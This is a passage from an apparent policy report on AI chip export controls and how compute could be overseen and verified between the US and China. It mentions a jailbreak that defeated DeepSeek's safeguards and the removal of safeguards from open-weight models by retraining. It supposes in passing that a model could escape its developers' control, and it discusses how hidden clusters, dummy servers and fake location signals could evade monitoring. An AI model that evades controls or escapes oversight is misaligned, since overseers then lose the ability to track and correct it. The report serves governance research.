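Critics of export controls often point to commercial satellites as proof that controls create rivals. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying an American-built satellite. A congressional committee later concluded that American companies had given China technical help without the required licences after launch failures. Congress moved commercial satellites to the munitions list, so from March 1999 exporters had to treat them much like weapons.

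The new rules slowed sales to nearly all foreign customers, including close allies. European manufacturers took advantage of this, and one of them, now called Thales Alenia Space, advertised satellites without controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of these satellites. In most industry counts, the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from well above half before the new rules to half or less by the mid-2000s. Congress allowed the president to relax the rules in 2013, though not for China.

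China responded by building its own communications satellites and had begun exporting them by 2007, although some of the early ones failed in orbit. On the whole, this supports the erosion argument, because American companies lost customers to foreign companies and China stopped needing American satellites. But some of the lost sales were due to a slump in demand for satellites after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000.

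The comparison with AI chips fails because satellites had other capable suppliers. European companies could already build good satellites, and their governments didn't copy the American rules. No company outside the American system can make a substitute for Nvidia's best chips, because doing so requires TSMC or a very similar manufacturer. The satellite rules also hurt sales to friendly countries, while most of the AI chip controls fall on China.

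The comparison works better for some of the equipment the allies control less strictly. If American toolmakers have to stop selling a machine but a Dutch or Japanese company can still sell a similar one, the American company loses a customer while China loses little. The comparison also fits the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, where ordinary buyers face delays because of what some other buyers might do. These ordinary buyers can't yet turn to an equally good supplier, but they have a reason to hope for one.

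Supply chain independence is hard to achieve, and a chain can look independent for years because nobody has examined all of it. In 2013 a US case against an American components supplier cast doubt on whether the satellites supposedly built without American parts were free of controlled parts, and Thales Alenia Space gave up the product line.

### Soviet computing under embargo

From 1949 until 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated a much broader embargo than today's chip controls through CoCom, restricting the Soviet bloc's access to computers and the equipment for making them. The Soviet Union did not become a strong rival in computing during its forty years under the embargo, which suggests that denial does not reliably produce strong rivals.

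The BESM-6, a Soviet computer from the 1960s, could do about a million operations per second, which was respectable for the time. At the end of the decade, Soviet leaders decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of developing their own line further. Copying gave them access to Western software, but each copy appeared years after the original, when IBM had already moved on. By the 1980s, most Western estimates put Soviet computers five to fifteen years behind Western ones, depending on the type. No important customer outside the Soviet bloc chose them over Western machines.

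Central planning could have produced much of the gap without any embargo, so the Soviet case may support the hardening argument less strongly than it appears to. Soviet factory managers had output targets and little reason to care whether customers liked the product. The country also had no mass market for electronics that could pay for new factories. China has competing chip designers and customers who buy hundreds of millions of phones a year, and its engineers can use most of the world's open-source software. The Soviet Union also bought few computers from the West, so the West had little trade it could threaten to cut off.

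The Soviet Union never came close to parity in computing, but it still built intercontinental missiles, a huge nuclear arsenal and space stations. It had enough computing power for the purposes that worried the West most. In terms of the toy example, the embargo worked in the proportional column and failed in the column where 20 units were enough.

The two cases suggest that how much the controlling states' power erodes depends heavily on whether capable suppliers exist outside their group. Satellite buyers had such suppliers, while the Soviet Union mostly lacked them for computers. AI chips fall in between, because China has no equally good outside supplier but is far better placed than the Soviet Union was to make its own.

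### China's leverage through rare earths

Clayton and colleagues' basic model lets only one country make threats, but China can make them too. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a trade crisis in which both sides suffer. If *L*ᵢ is the political pressure on the country under threat and *L*ⱼ the pressure on the country making it, the concession that bargaining produces is

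x = ½(Lᵢ − Lⱼ).

If China would lose 80 units from a cut-off and the controlling states would lose 20, the controlling states can obtain a concession worth 30. But they get nothing if China can retaliate and raise their loss to 80.

The model also accounts for public tolerance of shortages by letting supply fall by some share before the government comes under any pressure. A population that tolerates a 50 percent fall has the same effect as a purpose that needs only half the supply, so patriotism can partly substitute for a second supply chain. Chinese officials who tell companies to manage without Nvidia are, in effect, raising that tolerance.

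China's best means of retaliation is its control over rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, motors and precision equipment, including chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets containing them. Some car factories abroad had to stop work within weeks. The resulting talks led to a deal in which the United States lifted its restrictions on chip-design software.

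In a second, more ambitious round in October 2025, Beijing announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The rule closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Washington had just extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. After Xi and Trump met at the end of the month, each side suspended its new rule. Each gained little beyond relief from the other's measure, which is roughly what the formula predicts when the two losses are similar. The United States also suspended an export control under pressure, which China's production of Ascend chips had not brought about.

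China's leverage can also erode. When its rare earth exports to Japan were disrupted in 2010 during a dispute over islands, Japan invested in an Australian producer, and China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade. Yet in 2025 China still had enough control to stop factories on other continents. Japan's experience supports the idea that coercion makes customers look elsewhere, but it also shows that finding enough supply can take well over ten years.

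The United States has begun to copy China's industrial policy on rare earths. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in the American rare earth company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. Pollution and poor profits are bigger obstacles to refining rare earths than technical difficulty, so China's hold on refining is probably easier to break than ASML's hold on lithography. For the next few years, though, China's hold limits how much pressure Washington can put on Beijing, including through any new controls on chipmaking tools and memory.

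### China as a gatekeeper

Beijing also decides which foreign chips can enter its market. Keeping them out gives it little leverage over the United States, because Nvidia can sell the same factory capacity to other customers. H200 shipments to Chinese customers were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to EconoTimes. Shipments in the following quarter were $2.4 billion, still under 3 percent of the total revenue Nvidia had forecast for the July quarter. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* puts that forecast at roughly $91 billion.

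China could try to use its chips as the United States uses Nvidia's, by supplying foreign governments and then threatening to stop. For now it has few chips to offer. McGuire notes that the 35,000 GB300s planned for the United Arab Emirates alone had half as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei would make in China in 2025. A country like Malaysia or Egypt can also buy American chips, so if Beijing cut it off, it would lose little beyond the cost and delay of changing its software and machines.

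Washington refuses to supply Russia and Iran, so they can get advanced American chips only through smugglers. A reliable supply of Ascend chips would be worth a great deal to them, and Beijing could ask for more in return than it could from countries that Washington supplies. A few thousand chips would be enough for many military uses. The American guidance on Ascend chips would do little to stop such sales, because it works by threatening a buyer's access to American technology and business, and these countries have already lost most of that access.

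## Whether two supply chains make dangerous AI harder to oversee

When a Chinese company buys Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, the United States loses some leverage over the company and a way to find out where the chips are and what the company does with them. The second loss affects oversight, which means knowing who holds large amounts of computing power and what they use it for, and being able to stop dangerous uses. Oversight differs from denying supply, since a government can refuse to sell to a company and learn nothing about the chips it gets elsewhere.

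A government can also oversee its own companies much more easily than it can check on another state. Suppose a laboratory in Inner Mongolia starts a training run on 20,000 Ascend chips. Chinese officials could demand its records or cut off its electricity, while American officials might never hear of the run. Chinese oversight could be enough if the danger comes from a careless laboratory or a criminal customer. But if the Chinese government itself wants to build something dangerous, other states need verification, meaning their own evidence that China is following agreed rules.

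### Why chips are a point of oversight

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for overseeing AI through its hardware. Large collections of chips can be detected because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas a published algorithm is hard to withhold. Chips can be counted, and very few companies make them. The paper also warns that such oversight could invade privacy and concentrate power, and that better algorithms will let developers do more with fewer chips.

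A second supply chain mainly affects the fourth reason. Ascend chips use electricity and take up space like any other chips, but the companies that know who bought them answer to the Chinese government.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and they have to make sure that nobody is using large amounts of undeclared computing. The paper describes six ways to gather evidence, each largely independent of the others:

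- security features inside the chips that record what they run
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, which inspectors compare with the declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence gathering

Two supply chains make the first method much harder, because Washington would have to trust security features designed by Huawei, and Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's. The devices and sensors could be added to existing chips of either make, provided both sides had vetted them. Engineers still have to solve several technical problems before these methods are hard to cheat. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that goes in and out of a cluster even if the two sides have no processor they both trust, but it covers only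 clusters that inspectors already know about.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements. It makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics so that its conclusions would hold up in bad conditions, according to a summary by the research institute IAPS. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. This matters here because neither the US nor the Chinese government would let the other examine its best models.

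### How a second supply chain could defeat oversight

Washington can make tracking a condition of buying an Nvidia chip, but it can't attach conditions to a chip that Huawei sells to Alibaba. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how much proposals for international agreements depend on this leverage. Its plan for tracking new chips relies on TSMC's dominance in manufacturing and packaging, three foreign makers of HBM, and ASML. SMIC and the memory maker CXMT are outside that group. Under the plan, a factory would have to halt production if inspectors couldn't track its output. But no foreign government can order SMIC to stop, and an embargo would take months to have much effect.

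Untracked chips could then build up until someone has enough for a large secret training run. Rivalry makes China less likely to volunteer the missing information, because BIS could use a Chinese factory's yields and list of foreign machines to decide what to restrict next.

Most of the uncertainty about China's computing power comes from American-designed chips that are smuggled in or rented abroad. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for Chinese-designed chips at the end of 2025 is 540,000 H100-equivalents wide, compared with about 1.15 million for smuggled chips and 1.2 million for chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk is more confident in the domestic figure because it can draw on company reports, and stock market listings should bring more of them. Export controls caused some of the uncertainty, since nobody would smuggle chips they could buy openly.

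China's advanced factories are also few and easy to find. SMIC and Hua Hong are well known, and outside analysts have identified the pilot lines linked to Huawei. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips in the coming years, because it would be too large and complex.

Beijing has strong means of supervising these companies. State investors own large stakes in chipmakers, local governments build many of the computing centres, and state companies run the electricity grid. Officials evidently keep some count, since one gave a national total for AI computing power at the end of 2025. The count probably has gaps, because Beijing's restrictions on buying Nvidia chips give Chinese companies a reason to hide them from their own government as well as from Washington.

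Governments with separate chip supply chains can also bargain over inspections. If one alliance controlled every advanced chip, China would have to submit to inspections that it could not demand in return. If both sides have factories, each can open its own to inspection in exchange for access to the other's. The United States and the Soviet Union made this kind of exchange in a 1987 missile treaty, under which American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The treaty shows that rivals with separate industries can agree to monitor each other's factories, although chips are much harder to count than missiles.

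### What a counting error could mean

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI later put Huawei's output alone at 800,000. On ChinaTalk's figures, an Ascend 910C is worth about 0.77 of an H100, so if the 600,000 extra chips were all 910Cs, they would provide

600,000 × 0.77 = 462,000 H100-equivalents.

If a fifth of them were the older 910B, the total would be about 410,000. The higher figure is 1.7 times the size of the largest data centre operating in December 2025, which McGuire puts at about 275,000 H200s.

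At 35 percent utilisation, 462,000 H100-equivalents perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If frontier training runs have grown by 4.2 times a year since GPT-4, one at the end of 2025 took roughly 10²⁷ operations. The extra chips could finish it in

10²⁷ ÷ (1.6 × 10²⁰) = 6.3 × 10⁶ seconds, or about ten weeks.

An observer who trusted the lower estimate could therefore have missed enough chips for a frontier training run. But the difference is not good evidence of a hidden stockpile, because the two estimates differ in date and probably in scope, and IDC's shipment count later removed much of the doubt. Huawei had also spread the chips among many customers, whereas a single run would need most of them in one place.

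Much smaller errors would matter under a strict agreement. One percent of the difference, about 4,600 H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁵ operations in ten weeks. One of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above that amount, and others set limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Outside estimates of China's chips are far too inaccurate to enforce the lower limits.

### Registries and factory monitoring

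What an observer can learn depends on who made the chips and where they are.

| Method | What it can show | American chips outside China | Chinese chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Exporters can supply most of it | Needs Chinese consent |
| Factory monitoring | How many chips exist | Possible at TSMC | Rough estimates without consent |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is running | Possible through the chip's maker | Needs Chinese consent |
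| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present | Needs the host's cooperation | Needs Chinese consent |
| Monitoring of workloads | What the chips are doing | Needs the operator's cooperation | Needs Chinese consent |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | No consent needed | No consent needed |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Needs the utility's cooperation | Needs Chinese consent |
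| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false records | No consent needed | No consent needed |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that BIS create a registry listing the serial number and owner of every exported American chip. BIS already receives export filings, but those record what companies shipped, not what a data centre holds today. The registry would be much less reliable for chips that foreign companies resell, because BIS would need the cooperation of those companies and their governments to track them. Huawei has the sales records for its Ascend chips, so Beijing could build a registry of them quite easily, but Washington could not.

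Factory monitoring would count chips before they scattered. Outside analysts disagree by more than a factor of two about SMIC's advanced capacity, and an inspector at the factory gate could settle much of that. Small errors would still matter. At the yields assumed earlier for the Ascend 950, a wafer provides about 25 processors, each worth 0.51 of an H100. If 1,000 wafers went missing, they would provide

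1,000 × 25 × 0.51 = 12,750 H100-equivalents.

That is only about 5 percent of one month's output at the lowest estimate for China. Counting wafers would also not be enough if SMIC concealed its yields. A factory that reported that 35 percent of its dies worked when 45 percent did could hide more than a fifth of its working chips. Inspectors could check the reported number of chips against HBM supplies, but the 950PR, which accounts for half of the Ascends expected in 2026, probably doesn't use HBM. The best place to count is probably the packaging plant, where dies and memory become finished processors.

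### Location checks and the H20 dispute

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so that another device can't easily reply for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

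200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres.

A chip in Johor would pass easily. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the new chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A basic version works on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version for newer chips. The method can't track a chip in a warehouse or on a ship. Smugglers could also use unusually fast private connections to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take control of one of the servers. For Ascends, Huawei would have to install the software and let someone else check the answers.

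The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors, and its chief security officer wrote that building in kill switches would be a gift to hackers. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some server shipments they thought might be diverted to China.

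Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext. But the fear had some basis. Half of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches, and a Chinese buyer has no good way to confirm that an American chip lacks one. A check that measures only response times is less threatening because it reveals little and can't turn a chip off. The dispute shows that a tracking proposal can damage trust before any tracker exists.

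The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. The semiconductor industry's main association called its tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Congressman Bill Foster said in November that Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the end of that month, Nvidia announced tighter safeguards on its exports, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

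Congress is considering adding the bill to the annual defence act. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman objects that operators who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The objection is sound, but the quoted text would not stop the department from auditing unannounced.

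### Inspections and random returns

Inspectors can be fooled even when they visit the right building. American prosecutors allege that men linked to Supermicro filled a facility with dummy servers bearing manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, after sending the real ones to China. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that machines work and look for signs of tampering on the labels.

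They also describe a cheaper method, in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A modest sample can reveal a lot. If an operator has diverted 5 percent of its chips and BIS asks for 60, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95 percent.

If the operator had diverted only 1 percent, BIS would have to ask for about 300 chips to have the same chance. The method depends on a complete registry, because BIS can't ask for a chip it doesn't know exists.

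The International Atomic Energy Agency checked the sites that Iraq had declared and missed its secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. Inspectors under an AI agreement with China would need the same range, because they could verify every declared Ascend chip in a data centre outside Beijing and still not know about an undeclared cluster in another province.

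### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can look for undeclared data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Such a site needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on a building of its size. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

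Chinese chips make hiding harder, because they use more electricity for the same arithmetic. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts. Its 384 chips are worth about 296 H100s, so a site full of these systems would reach 10 megawatts with only

10,000 ÷ 560 × 296 = 5,300 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records could help find smaller sites, because AI data centres draw fairly constant power day and night. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, and a foreign government would need Chinese utilities to share their records.

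These limits assume the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. At 35 percent utilisation, a hidden site with 10,000 could repeat GPT-4's training in just over two months. One with 100,000 would need more than three and a half years for a run of the size estimated for the end of 2026. Outside observation is therefore much better at catching an attempt to reach the frontier than an attempt to repeat what laboratories could do a few years ago. Better algorithms will make the repeat attempts even harder to catch, because they reduce the computing power needed for any given capability.

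### Chinese rules and laboratory safeguards

China regulates AI services more closely than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The accompanying standard, which mostly covers political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters, requires them to test models with large sets of questions. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

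These rules don't cover training directly. They exempt developers who don't offer the service to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model for its own use without registering it. A government framework updated in September 2025 discusses loss of human control and the risk of AI helping people make weapons, but it isn't binding. Western rules for training are fairly new as well. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law passed in 2025 requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish their safety plans.

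Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that covered testing for dangerous behaviour. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with limits for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much these voluntary measures change what developers do. In September 2025 an American government testing centre reported that, when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The centre belongs to a rival government and the model is now old, but the difference was very large.

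Beijing already makes companies register and test AI models. It could extend these rules to more serious dangers without foreign help, by adding questions about weapons and covering training runs above a certain size. None of this would depend on whose chips the companies used, but foreign governments would still have to accept the results without verifying them.

### The limits that open weights set

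Once a developer publishes a model's weights, overseeing large clusters does little to control how people use it. If each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, the weights need

1.6 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 800 gigabytes.

A single server with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. No satellite could find it, and it has half the chips needed to trigger monitoring under the strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten examine. Its owner can also retrain a model to remove the model's safeguards, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

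A government can use its control over large amounts of computing power to oversee open models only before their release, by requiring tests during or after training. This would be true even if Nvidia made every AI chip. A second supply chain makes oversight harder only by giving people who can't buy American chips another way to run the models. Because several of the leading open developers are Chinese, Beijing is in the best position to require the tests.

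### Does denial buy time or feed a race?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that the most powerful AI would need millions of chips, and that if export controls kept China from getting them, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such systems, at least for a time. The essay is mainly about military and political power. Amodei linked the controls to safety more directly that April, arguing that democracies with a clear lead could use part of it to learn to understand their models before going further.

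A rough calculation shows how much time is at stake. If Chinese companies have 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimates, and American developers can use all the rest, the Americans have about six times as much. With frontier training runs growing by 4.2 times a year, the lead in time is

ln(6) ÷ ln(4.2) = 1.25 years,

or 15 months. This assumes that both sides put the same share of their computing power into their largest run. China's actual delay may be shorter, because its laboratories can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models. The controls also account for only part of the 15 months.

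A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that the United States might not need an international agreement if strong export controls preserved its lead and very strong security prevented the theft of its model weights. But when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. If officials still fear being overtaken when they are 15 months ahead, they won't slow down, even if denying China chips gives them time to.

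Critics of denying China chips argue that the policy creates a fear of falling behind. Baker and colleagues report that this fear seems to have led lawmakers in both countries to back away from stricter AI rules. But competition alone could explain this, and it would exist without export controls. The H20 dispute is better evidence, because Chinese officials cited an American proposal for enforcing the controls as a reason to distrust American hardware. Any agreement would require China to accept foreign monitoring devices in its data centres, which will be harder to arrange if Beijing sees monitoring as a tool for denying it chips.

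The two approaches may be easier to combine than either side of this argument suggests. Baker and colleagues think reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some bans on whole countries. China would then gain something by being open, although that gain shrinks as Huawei makes more chips.

### Talks in late 2026

The two governments resumed talks about AI risks while these disputes continued. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the Trump administration held its first AI dialogue with China around the time of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, although Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails.

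Xi told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. The White House then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical apart from that term. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

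*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). About a week later, BIS issued its rule on rented computing. The compute controls have evidently not stopped the two governments from talking, but so far they have promised only to exchange views on risks and benefits and to communicate about incidents.

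Wider efforts have not produced inspections either. The United States and China both signed the declaration at the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023, but the United States refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. That August the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, but neither can inspect a data centre.

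Chinese and American officials could use an incident channel to warn each other if a Chinese model escaped its developers' control or an American one helped someone attack a power grid. The channel could work without inspections or a count of either side's chips. A limit on training would need much more, including access to SMIC's and TSMC's factories, to packaging plants, and to large data centres in both countries.
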